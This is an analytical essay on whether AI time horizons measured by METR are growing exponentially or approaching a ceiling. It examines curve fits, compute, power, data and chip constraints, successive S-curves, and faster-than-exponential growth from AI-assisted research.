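In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the paper first in his list of S-curves that people had seen too early. He reproduced a chart by Tenobrus, an online commentator, in which the next AI system released after the analysis lies far above the fitted curve. The chart is a fair test of the curve, but Alexander presents the curve as the future that the Wharton researchers thought likely, when they had offered it as an alternative that deserved attention.

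METR's 2025 trend, the exponential that the sigmoid was meant to replace, was also too low for February 2026. Opus 4.6's horizon was nearly three times the trend's scaled value, and the sigmoid was slightly closer. The faster exponential calculated earlier from METR's 131-day doubling time since 2023 fit the result better than either. But that doubling time depends on a starting date that analysts can choose after seeing growth speed up, so its success so far is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

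Least squares with error measured in minutes showed a plateau in late 2025, but a few months later the same method could have shown explosive growth. A 12-hour point at the end of the series outweighs everything before it, so the fit would favour whichever curve turns upwards most sharply.

### Ceilings that are still possible

We know from Mythos only that any ceiling is above about 16 hours. Suppose the ceiling is 160 hours, just short of the one-month threshold, and the early doubling time is four months. A system with a 12-hour horizon would be at 7.5% of that ceiling, and the doubling time would have lengthened by about nine days, to 4.3 months. METR's estimates of the doubling time since 2023 and since 2024 differ by six weeks, so a nine-day change would be too small to detect.

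If that curve started from Opus 4.6, it would reach its inflection point in about April 2027, at a horizon of 80 hours. An exponential would then be at 148 hours. This difference of almost a factor of two might just be visible, even with intervals as wide as those of recent years, if METR could measure horizons that long.

### Other fits to METR's data

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, fits four kinds of trend to METR's results, modeling an underlying ability rather than hours. The trends are a straight line, a quadratic that allows growth to accelerate, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve with a ceiling on ability. The forecasts depend heavily on the choice of trend, but the data provide little evidence about which trend is right. The post therefore concludes that forecasts rest mostly on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

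If ability rises linearly with the logarithm of the horizon, this S-curve behaves like the logistic in log hours described earlier. A recent acceleration therefore doesn't count against it as it does against the curve Ge and colleagues fitted. But it has a fourth parameter, and the data are already barely enough to determine three.

The post mentions a visible kink in METR's series but doesn't fit a model with one. Korenblit replied by fitting two straight lines, with the date where they join estimated from the data. The break came in early 2024, and the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14, nearly eight times as steep. The usable data don't go back to the earliest systems, so the first slope is based on little data.

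Korenblit used Bayesian stacking to compare the bent line with a straight one. This method splits 100% of the weight between models according to how well they predict in combination. The bent line got 64%, which he calls "a lean, not a clear win", because the two fit almost equally well.

A break in the trend in 2024 would weaken both sides' arguments. METR trusts its exponential mainly because the record goes back to 2019, but after a break only the data since 2024 would describe the current trend. A break would also count against Ge and colleagues, because growth would have sped up rather than slowed down. A plateau could still follow, since a new training method could speed up progress for a while and then stop producing gains. Kwa and colleagues suspect that training AI systems to carry out long series of actions has sped up growth since 2024, and that this may have been a one-time gain.

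Korenblit also checked whether errors in the task lengths could change the result. For tasks with both an estimated and a measured human time, about 60% of METR's estimates are within a factor of three of the measured time. He therefore raised the typical error in his model from a factor of 2.2 to 3.5, and the results hardly changed. This makes bad time estimates less likely to explain the ambiguity. Timing the tasks more accurately would improve the estimates of individual horizons but probably wouldn't settle which curve is right.

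These fits all use METR's results, so they are not independent of one another. The horizons in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also come directly from METR's analysis. Agreement between them shows that analysts can reproduce the trend from the same test results, but a flaw in METR's tasks would affect them all.

### The top of the task suite

Kwa and colleagues explain that to measure a horizon of a given length, METR needs many tasks of about that length, and the AI system has to succeed on roughly half of them. The original suite has tasks of up to 30 hours, but very few near that limit. Longer tasks are expensive because skilled people have to spend days on each one, and the success criteria for realistic long tasks are often too complicated to score automatically.

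For horizons beyond the longest tasks, the estimate depends on how rarely an AI system fails. Suppose, as an illustration, that the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the enlarged suite are spread evenly over lengths of 8, 16 and 30 hours, and that METR's success curve has a slope β of 1. The expected number of extra successes when the horizon doubles is then:

| Horizon rises from | to | Extra successes on 31 long tasks |
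|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 32 hours | 4.8 |
| 64 hours | 128 hours | 2.8 |
| 160 hours | 320 hours | 1.4 |

If time horizons had levelled off at a logistic ceiling of 160 hours, AI would solve one or two fewer long tasks in this suite than if they had grown exponentially to 320 hours. One faulty scorer could hide or create that difference, so METR could not use this suite to tell whether AI had stopped just below the one-month threshold or gone well past it.

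The task suite's limit could be mistaken for a limit on AI. METR can reliably measure horizons only up to 16 hours, so if an analyst recorded every stronger system at that value, the chart would go flat. METR avoids this by reporting "at least 16 hours", but a curve fitted to that point as an exact measurement would still bend downwards because of the suite's limit.

The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR rates a task by the times of the people who succeeded, and on many of the longer tasks fewer than half did. People who succeed are probably faster than average, so Kwa and colleagues expect these ratings to be too low, which would make METR's estimate of AI progress too low as well. When they applied the horizon method to the human testers, who could spend up to eight hours on a task, they got a horizon of only about an hour and a half. They consider that figure artificially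 low because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early, but it still shows how hard it is to get a reliable human standard for tasks this long.

The longer tasks in METR's updated plot could let METR detect a higher ceiling, but they also change the measure again. To tell whether a bend in the curve comes from a change in AI progress or from the new tasks, analysts will need results for the same systems on both the old and new task suites, like those METR provided in January 2026.

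## Where a ceiling on AI capability could come from

For AI, the nearest equivalent to Hubbert's estimate of recoverable oil is a limit on the computing power, money, electricity, chips, data or time that progress depends on. Most of the known limits would slow growth without stopping it, and even a firm limit on one of these inputs implies only a rough ceiling on capability.

### From a limit on compute to a limit on capability

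Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Suppose that capability is a power of compute:

capability = compute^a

A 1% rise in compute then raises capability by about a%. What happens to capability in the long run depends on how compute grows:

| Compute | Capability | Thresholds crossed |
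|---|---|---|
| Keeps its exponential growth rate g | Exponential, at rate ag | All |
| Grows exponentially, but more slowly | Exponential, with a longer doubling time | All, later |
| Grows linearly | Grows as a power of time, t^a | All, much later |
| Levels off at K_c | Levels off at K_c^a | Only those below K_c^a |

Only the last row has a ceiling. A tenfold error in K_c changes that ceiling by a factor of 10^a.

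In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate that the exponent *a* is about 0.454 for METR's time horizon. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family share nearly the same algorithms. On that estimate, a tenfold error in the compute limit changes the ceiling on the horizon by a factor of 2.8. Raising the horizon from 12 hours to 167 would take 330 times as much compute. If the best estimate of the limit were 330 times today's compute, but could be ten times too high or too low, the ceiling could be anywhere from 59 to 475 hours.

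The exponent is uncertain because most of the horizons used to estimate it were inferred from other benchmarks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a horizon that doubles every seven months implies an exponent of about 0.5, while one that doubles every four months implies 0.9. With an exponent of 0.9, reaching a horizon of 167 hours would take only 19 times as much effective compute.

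Other measures respond far less to compute. The philosopher Toby Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that halving an AI model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. That is an exponent of about 0.05, so misjudging the compute limit by a factor of ten would change the lowest achievable error by only about a tenth.

A slowdown and a ceiling are mathematically distinct, but the difference can matter little in practice. If compute quadruples every year, it reaches 330 times its present level in 4.2 years. If it quadruples in the first year and then rises by the same absolute amount every year, reaching that level takes 110 years. The horizon does eventually cross 167 hours, but too late to matter to anyone planning for the next few decades.

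Better algorithms also raise capability when compute is fixed. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, algorithms multiply compute by a factor A, which grows according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

E is the compute that goes into experiments, λ measures how much those experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E stays fixed, and A is 1 today and growing at rate g, the solution is

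A = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

So even if compute stopped growing, the horizon would keep rising as a power of time, and it would reach a ceiling only if algorithms stopped improving too. The speed of the rise depends heavily on β. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms currently improve about 3.5-fold a year. With compute frozen and algorithms initially improving at that rate, the horizon would take 12 years to rise from 12 to 167 hours if β is 0.3, 27 years if it is 0.5, and 260 years if it is 1.

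### The compute available by 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. For comparison, the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The last column of the table applies the exponent of 0.454 and assumes no improvement in algorithms.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4's compute | Increase in time horizon |
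|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 40–4,000 | 5- to 43-fold |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 200–10,000 | 11- to 66-fold |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 120–400,000 | 9- to 350-fold |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 6,000–200,000 | 52- to 255-fold |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times Grok 4's compute, would probably be feasible, and that power would likely be the first constraint. If a system with a 12-hour horizon had used as much compute as Grok 4, a run of that size would extend the horizon to 182 hours, just past the one-month threshold. A run at the low end of the power estimate would extend it to only 64 hours. But if algorithms also improved 3.5-fold a year for four years, both horizons would be about ten times longer, well past the threshold.

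These numbers are estimates of how much compute the world could supply by a certain date. Supply can keep growing after 2030, so none of them is a value of K.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all continue to the end of the decade. It identifies a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of an earlier slowdown. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions of computing capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is still exponential but down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of further slowing since 2024 aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

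The leading developers' use of compute can grow faster than the world's total supply for a while, because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the three companies' use quadrupled every year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it after about three years, and from then on their use could grow only as fast as the total.

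A shortage of compute for running AI systems would limit how many people use the most capable ones, rather than how capable those systems are. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a given model grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. It predicts that prices for the best systems will rise and everyday users will shift to smaller ones.

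### Money, power and chips

Epoch AI estimates that capital spending by Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle is growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow is growing about 23% (reported in The Next Web, 2026). If those trends continue, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the operating cash flow left after capital spending, had already fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

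Cash flow isn't a hard limit, because companies can borrow or sell shares. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that the same five companies had raised $255 billion this way by June, more than twice their total for 2025. But investors could lose patience, and spending might then grow only as fast as cash flow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, so compute would still grow 1.8-fold a year in that case. If the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, and fourfold annual growth in compute corresponds to a four-month doubling time, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen to nine months. The horizon would then go from 12 to 167 hours in 34 months instead of 15.

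Electric power has a similar effect, on a longer timescale. In work with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI projects that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, and finds that the power needed for a frontier run has more than doubled every year. If it kept doubling every year after 2030, a single run would need 477 gigawatts, the average electricity output of the United States in 2023, by about 2035 to 2037. This growth therefore can't last much longer than that unless electricity supply expands enormously.

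A fixed supply of electricity would still allow some growth, because chips do more calculations per watt every year (about 28% more, in Epoch AI's 2024 estimate) and developers can train for longer. Before 2030, the need for more power mainly adds cost and delay. Epoch AI estimated that the infrastructure to power a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips, and that developers could add large amounts of gas or solar generation within three to five years.

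Delays are also the main problem with chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processors themselves, as the bottlenecks in 2025. Manufacturers can expand both, but larger expansions take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year between planning a project and using it. Investors want to see returns before they commit to the next step, so longer waits also delay the steps that follow. Epoch AI estimates that a developer would have a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2035, rather than in 2030 as the earlier trend suggested.

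Even if each tenfold increase in compute took a year longer than the one before, compute would eventually pass every level, so this slowdown still isn't a ceiling. Compute would grow more slowly than any exponential but faster than any fixed power of time. The slowdown had not appeared in spending by late 2026. The forecast started from OpenAI's compute spending growing 2.2-fold a year, and the newer figure is threefold. Developers can also beat the usual lead times, as xAI did when it built its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

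A government could impose a limit. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes caps on resource use, partly to stop efficiency gains from increasing total consumption. A fixed cap on compute would slow capability growth, but to hold capability constant, regulators would have to tighten the cap every year by as much as algorithms improved.

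### Data

Among these inputs, human-written text comes closest to a fixed stock. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web contained about 500 trillion words and would grow 50% by 2030. It also estimated that images, video and audio might triple the usable total.

The standard Chinchilla loss formula, which Whitfill and colleagues use, shows how a fixed stock of text could produce a true ceiling. It divides a language model's prediction error into three parts: one is permanent, one shrinks as the model gets bigger, and one shrinks as the training data grow. If the data stop growing, the third part stays where it is, and making the model larger cannot push the error below the sum of that part and the permanent one.

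Results from Whitfill and colleagues may show the start of this effect. Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3 on the same text, and the estimated horizons level off somewhat for the largest models. When the researchers corrected for the mismatch between model size and data, a single straight line fitted better, with R² rising from 0.906 to 0.949.

But the height of a data ceiling is very uncertain. Developers normally increase model size and data together, so the compute they can put to good use grows with roughly the square of the data. Epoch AI's range for usable data spans a factor of 50, which corresponds to a factor of more than 3,000 in compute.

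Developers can also generate new data. Genewein and colleagues think AI systems may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by learning from their own attempts at tasks, in simulations or in the real world. This works best where a computer can check the result, as with code or mathematics. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum forecast, is less optimistic, citing signs that such training mostly brings out abilities the model already had. If that is right, the stock of human text matters more than recent progress on coding tasks suggests.

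### The time that experiments take

More computing power doesn't speed up a clinical trial or a crop's growth proportionally, but slow experiments don't create a ceiling by themselves. Suppose AI can complete only a certain number of rounds of experiments each year. If each round improves capability by the same percentage, capability grows exponentially, but at a limited rate. If each round adds the same amount, growth is linear. Capability levels off only if the gains shrink fast enough, for example if each round adds half as much as the one before.

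Epoch AI uses the term "latency wall" for a limit on how much compute a developer can use in a training run of a given length. Each training step can't start until the previous one finishes, and beyond a certain point, processing more data at once stops helping. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would go from Grok 4's level to Epoch AI's estimated limit in five to eight years. But a run twice as long could use about twice as much compute, and Epoch AI thinks different network designs or faster communication could raise the limit.

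### Forecasts of a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues model how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. In their model, when experimental compute (E) grows exponentially, the growth rate of algorithms (A) settles at λ/β times that of E. Slower compute growth therefore slows algorithmic progress too, and the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the horizon's.

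They apply this to OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and assume that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it reaches a one-month horizon seven years later than on the simple trend. Higher thresholds are delayed longer because more of the progress needed to reach them comes after the slowdown begins.

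The model assumes that compute is the bottleneck in research, so it rules out AI researchers speeding up progress without more hardware. If human researchers are added to the model, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Kwa and colleagues expected a milder effect, in which limits on compute would slow horizon growth "somewhat" and extra investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss.

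The projected dates now look less reliable than the mechanism, because the 2029 date assumes a doubling time of seven months and horizons have since grown faster. If horizons doubled every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, they would reach 167 hours in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then delay only higher thresholds.

As a robustness check, Whitfill and colleagues let the exponent fall as compute grows. The delay for a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven. They present this as a longer delay, but their formula also implies a ceiling. With X for compute and b and ρ for constants, it is

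log horizon = constant + b(X^ρ − 1)/ρ

Their estimate of ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks towards zero as compute grows. The last term cannot exceed b/|ρ|, so even unlimited compute would produce only a finite horizon. If compute grows exponentially, the horizon follows a Gompertz curve. This ceiling comes from diminishing returns and does not require a shortage of any input. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence for a falling exponent weak, and a curve fitted to 30 data points from two model families gives little information about how high such a ceiling would be.

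Ord also expects a slowdown, for a different reason. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Developers had been using much less compute for this than for initial training, so they could increase it very quickly. Ord thought there was room for about a tenfold increase before it matched the compute used for initial training, and perhaps another tenfold after that. Beyond that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as developers' total compute. He adds that METR's horizons might keep rising anyway if developers spend more on running the systems. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so progress comparable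 to that of the past six years could take 20 to 25 years.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that effective compute would grow quickly even if investment stayed at a fixed share of GDP. It assumes threefold annual gains from algorithms and 1.4-fold gains from hardware, which together raise effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years. The disagreement is about whether algorithms can keep improving at that pace without more compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues cite a value of about 0.95 for λ/β. In their model, with that value and experimental compute growing 1.4-fold a year, algorithms would also improve only 1.4-fold a year, and a tenfold rise in effective compute would take 3.5 years. Effective compute grows without limit in both cases.

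### Limits in the tasks themselves

Some tasks have a best possible result. No player can do better than perfect play at chess, and no forecaster can predict the flips of a fair coin better than chance. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow roughly exponentially, so each halving of the initial error extends a useful forecast by the same amount of time. If errors double every two days, measuring the initial conditions a thousand times more accurately adds about 20 days. True randomness would limit the forecast regardless of the forecaster's ability.

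Such a limit applies to a particular task, and other tasks may have plenty of room for improvement. Kwa and colleagues note that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon on METR's scale, meaning it could complete tasks of any length that people can. They add that this wouldn't make it arbitrarily capable.

### Whether a ceiling lies near human level

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum essay from around 2023, argues that AI will level off near human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". Its author, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, expects the upper limit to resemble a very intelligent person who could remember everything humanity knows. The essay argues that chips are approaching physical limits, the largest gains from better algorithms come early, and developers have already used much of the best text. It concludes that AI would then have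 to produce new knowledge through slow experiments, and that the world is too unpredictable for even a brilliant planner to control.

The essay is right that a single constraint is enough to end exponential growth, but this doesn't show how high the ceiling is. A shortage of electricity or chips could stop progress far below human level or far above it, since neither is related to how well people think. Commenters on the essay point out that human intelligence has limits that computers don't share: neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. One commenter accepts that growth will follow a sigmoid but expects it to level off far above human level.

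Data is the one constraint clearly connected to human performance, because a system that only imitates human writing might well stop near the level of the best writers. Commenters reply that people learn from far less text than AI does, so better algorithms must be possible. The author answers that evolution may have built much of what people know into the brain, which would make people a poor example of learning from scratch. This answer is reasonable for data, but it doesn't affect the argument about speed and size.

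The essay also concedes that AI surpassed human players at Go and chess by practising in simulation, but argues that the real world is too hard to simulate. Software and mathematics turned out to be more like games, because a computer can check many of the results. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI achievements in both fields. In one example, AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted fixes for them. Where only people can judge the work, imitation and human feedback matter more, and a ceiling near human level is more plausible. METR's finding that judgment lagged behind coding fits this, though the lag could also mean slower growth.

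Unpredictability could limit AI capability, but it isn't a reason to expect the limit to be at human level. Chaos limits weather forecasts, yet computer models predict the weather much better than an unaided person can. No one knows how far AI could exceed people in business or politics before reaching a similar limit.

Genewein and colleagues think progress might continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, but consider it equally possible that current methods will reach their natural limits by then.

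Even if individual AI systems leveled off near human ability, their total output could keep growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. Many more copies of a system could then run on the same budget, so AI could still cross a threshold defined by the total work it does.

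## Ceilings that move: successive S-curves and AI that speeds up AI research

A logistic curve assumes a fixed ceiling, but real ceilings sometimes rise. A better engine or a new way to train AI can make it possible to reach a level of performance that was previously out of reach. Whether capability crosses a given threshold then depends on where the ceiling is today and how much further it rises.

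### A ceiling that grows exponentially

Let the ceiling grow at a constant rate g, lower than capability's own early growth rate r:

K(t) = K₀ e^(gt)

Capability still follows dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K). Write u for C/K, the share of the current ceiling that capability has reached. The proportional growth rate of u is capability's minus the ceiling's, or r(1 − u) − g, which gives

du/dt = (r − g) u [1 − u / (1 − g/r)]

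This is a logistic equation again, with growth rate r − g and a ceiling of 1 − g/r. Capability therefore settles at the fraction 1 − g/r of the moving ceiling and then grows exponentially at the ceiling's rate, g, so it eventually crosses every fixed threshold.

In the earlier illustration, the time horizon starts at 12 hours and at first doubles every four months. With a fixed ceiling of 160 hours, it never reaches the 167-hour threshold. The next table lets that ceiling rise and adds a threshold of 2,000 hours, about a year of human work.

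| Ceiling doubles every | Horizon settles at this share of the ceiling | Crosses 167 hours after | Crosses 2,000 hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67% | 19 months | 4.3 years |
| 2 years | 83% | 21 months | 7.8 years |
| 5 years | 93% | 25 months | 19 years |
| 10 years | 97% | 29 months | 37 years |
| Never | 100% | never | never |

Even if the ceiling takes ten years to double, the horizon passes 167 hours in under three years, because the ceiling starts close to that, at 160 hours. The date for 2,000 hours depends almost entirely on how fast the ceiling grows. With no ceiling, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in 30 months.

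Once capability has settled behind a rising ceiling, its growth is exactly exponential, so an analyst can't tell from a chart whether the doubling time is set by capability's own growth rate or by the ceiling's. The difference matters if the ceiling stops rising, because capability can then grow only by a further factor of 1/(1 − g/r). If the ceiling had been doubling every year, the horizon would rise by another 50% and level off, even though years of steady growth had shown no sign of slowing.

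The ceiling doesn't have to grow exponentially for this to work. For any K(t), the logistic equation has the solution

1/C(t) = e^(−rt)/C₀ + r ∫₀ᵗ e^(−r(t−s)) / K(s) ds

The first term shrinks towards zero, and the second is a running average of past values of 1/K, weighted towards recent ones. If K rises without limit, however slowly, 1/C falls towards zero and capability crosses every threshold. If K levels off, capability crosses only the thresholds below K's final value.

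### The airspeed record

Ceilings usually rise in steps, as a new technology replaces one near its limit. The airspeed record rose this way, through three or four generations of technology by Astral Codex Ten's count.

People have underestimated that record before. Sunday Magazine's *325 Miles an Hour by Air Predicted* recalls a 1923 New York Times Magazine article in which some scientists put the maximum speed at 325 miles an hour "with present types". George Stainforth flew at 336 in 1929, when all aircraft still had propellers. The scientists were sensible to limit their estimate to present types, but it was still too low.

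Later the pace changed as well as the level. AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical trends to help forecast AI, finds in *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* that the record rose by an average of 16 miles an hour each year until 1956. The Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, then beat it by as much as 19 years of progress at the earlier rate. From that flight until 1965, the record rose by 129 miles an hour each year. Then the succession ended, and the current record dates from 1976.

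The land speed record followed the same pattern. It had not changed for 24 years before jet cars arrived. AI Impacts (2019) reports that wheel-driven cars held the record until the first turbojet cars appeared in 1963, and that progress jumped from 1.8 to 164 mph per year at around that time.

A long plateau is therefore poor evidence that a ceiling is final. In the record for the highest altitude a person has reached, AI Impacts counts one halt that ended after 16 years and another that began around 1970 and had lasted 53 years at the time of the count. Ten years into either halt, no one could have told from the record alone whether it would end soon.

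A succession of new technologies also doesn't guarantee that a quantity will cross every threshold. If each one adds an S-curve on top of the last, the final ceiling is the sum of their heights. If a new technology arrives every ten years and is ten times as good as the last, the total grows almost exponentially, doubling about every three years. But if each new technology adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches twice the first one's height, even if new ones keep arriving forever.

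### Three waves of AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, apply this idea to the history of AI. They add up several logistic curves:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave i has a height aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ and a width wᵢ, which is the inverse of its growth rate. The main data are a cumulative count of famous AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The table compares a three-wave model with other curves for all systems together. Its last column gives the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, so lower is better.

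| Curve | R² | Average percentage error | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three logistic waves | 0.9996 | 3% | 168.6 |
| Log-periodic power law | 0.9995 | 15% | 168.9 |
| Single logistic | 0.985 | 50% | 371.1 |
| Exponential | 0.945 | 35% | 443.7 |

The result is strong evidence that a single exponential doesn't describe seventy years that included two slumps in AI research. Jin and colleagues take it as strong evidence against exponential growth, but a single logistic doesn't describe the period either, and it fits worse in percentage terms. The runner-up also complicates their conclusion. It is a log-periodic power law, a curve analysts have used for financial bubbles, in which growth speeds up towards a critical date. By AIC it is practically tied with three S-curves, but it implies a very different future.

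The third wave has a fitted midpoint in mid-2024. Its height is 1,665 systems, 26 times that of the second wave. Jin and colleagues expect it to fade around 2035–2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. They date the end of a wave to two standard deviations after its midpoint, when a logistic curve is 97% complete.

The midpoint is suspicious because the data stop in 2023 and the fitted ceiling is a little over twice the curve's value in that year, which is the typical error that Sandberg and colleagues found in logistic fits. Jin and colleagues checked their result against the number of AI papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2008 and 2023, and got a midpoint in late 2024. But that check ends in the same year and uses the same kind of curve, so it is open to the same error. The fit for papers on language processing puts the midpoint in early 2022, which would mean that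 fewer of them appeared each year after ChatGPT's release than before it.

Counts of systems or papers are weak evidence about capability, even when a curve fits them well. A count gives a minor variant the same weight as GPT-4. If the field produced the same number of famous systems every year and each was twice as capable as the last, the annual count would be flat while capability grew exponentially. The number of papers also depends on how many researchers there are and whether companies publish their best work, so it can fall without systems getting any worse.

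As a further check, Jin and colleagues fit logistic curves to two inputs, internet use and the number of transistors on graphics chips, and both curves level off after 2035. Their internet data come from a World Bank series that gives users as a percentage of the population, so that curve would have to level off even if the amount of data on the internet kept doubling.

The model does not predict when a fourth wave might start. A perfect fit to the first two waves would have given a ceiling of about 80 famous systems, but the model's fitted curve had passed 750 by 2023.

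### Base ability times reasoning

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* also contains a model with successive S-curves, and this one concerns capability itself. Ge, Bastani and Bastani multiply base ability, which grew as developers used more data and bigger models, by reasoning ability, which developers began to train with OpenAI's o1:

h = γ₁ b(d) [1 + γ₂ q(d)]

Here h is METR's time horizon, b is base ability and q is reasoning ability, both of which depend on the release date d. For systems without reasoning training, q is zero. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. They tried three shapes for b and q:

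| Shape of b and q | Mean squared error (square minutes) | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 203.69 | 14 |
| Spline (a flexible curve made of joined polynomials) | 511.80 | 23 |
| Exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 |

The sigmoid performs best, but the spline's result is a reason not to conclude much from that. A spline with enough freedom can imitate a sigmoid, so a large gap between them probably reflects how Ge and colleagues constrained and fitted the curves more than the shape of AI progress.

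If base ability and reasoning each follow a sigmoid, base ability inflects on 21 November 2024, shortly after o1-preview came out. Reasoning inflects on 6 June 2026, exactly one year after their single sigmoid does.

A theorem in the paper covers the product of several sigmoids that have equal growth rates and heights, with inflection points evenly spaced at least 2.9 of their early doubling times apart. Before the first inflection, the product grows exponentially, at the sum of the components' rates. Between the first and last inflections, it keeps growing while one component after another levels off. After the last inflection, it is at least a quarter of the way to its ceiling, which it can't pass.

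Three components that each double every 12 months would make capability double every 4 months at first. The doubling time would rise to about 6 months after the first inflection and about 12 after the second, and capability would stop doubling after the third.

In the theorem's version, doublings only get slower, but METR's data since 2024 show them getting faster. The fitted model can reproduce a speed-up because its formula includes a "1 +". While reasoning is a small addition, its growth hardly affects the total, but as it becomes a large one, the total grows faster. The theorem leaves out the "1 +", so although it supports the claim that a fixed set of technologies ends in a plateau, it doesn't support the claim that a product of sigmoids explains the recent acceleration.

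Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the two-stage story some independent support. It fitted several candidate curves to each of four measures of capability and compared how well they predicted data held out from the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. This is consistent with either a second S-curve starting on top of a first one or a lasting change to a faster exponential.

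The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Newer systems had already exceeded both by then. Claude Opus 4.6 was at nearly three times METR's old trend, so it must have exceeded this model's forecast by a similar factor.

The height of the plateau can be estimated only roughly. Reasoning is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the reasoning factor can at most double from there. If base ability was at 80% of its ceiling in June 2026, the horizon could rise by at most a factor of 2.5 in total. Starting from METR's old trend, that gives a ceiling of about 10 hours on the original tasks, or 15 on the enlarged suite. Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, seems to have passed that ceiling before the reasoning inflection was due.

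The plateau depends on the assumption that the formula needs only two components, and that assumption matters more than the number. Ge and colleagues say that progress will plateau unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and that whether to expect one is a question for people who know the field. If the ceiling is 10 hours, a single breakthrough that multiplied it by 17 would bring a 167-hour horizon within reach, and so would two that each multiplied it by slightly more than four. The METR data can't be used to estimate how likely either is, because they contain at most one such breakthrough.

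### Growth that is faster than exponential

One reason to expect more breakthroughs is that AI now does some of the research that produces better AI. If more capable systems speed up that research, the proportional growth rate rises along with capability. The simplest equation for this is

dC/dt = kC^p, with p greater than 1

Its solution is hyperbolic growth:

C(t) = C₀ (1 − t/t*)^(−1/(p−1)), where t* = 1/((p − 1)g₀)

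and g₀ is the proportional growth rate at the start. Capability becomes infinite at t*, so the curve crosses every threshold before that date. The crossing time is

t = t* [1 − (C₀/D)^(p−1)]

The curve again starts at 12 hours, with an initial doubling time of four months. If p is 1.1, it crosses 167 hours after 13 months, only two months before the exponential does, and becomes infinite in month 58. If p is 2, it crosses 167 hours after 5.4 months and becomes infinite after 5.8.

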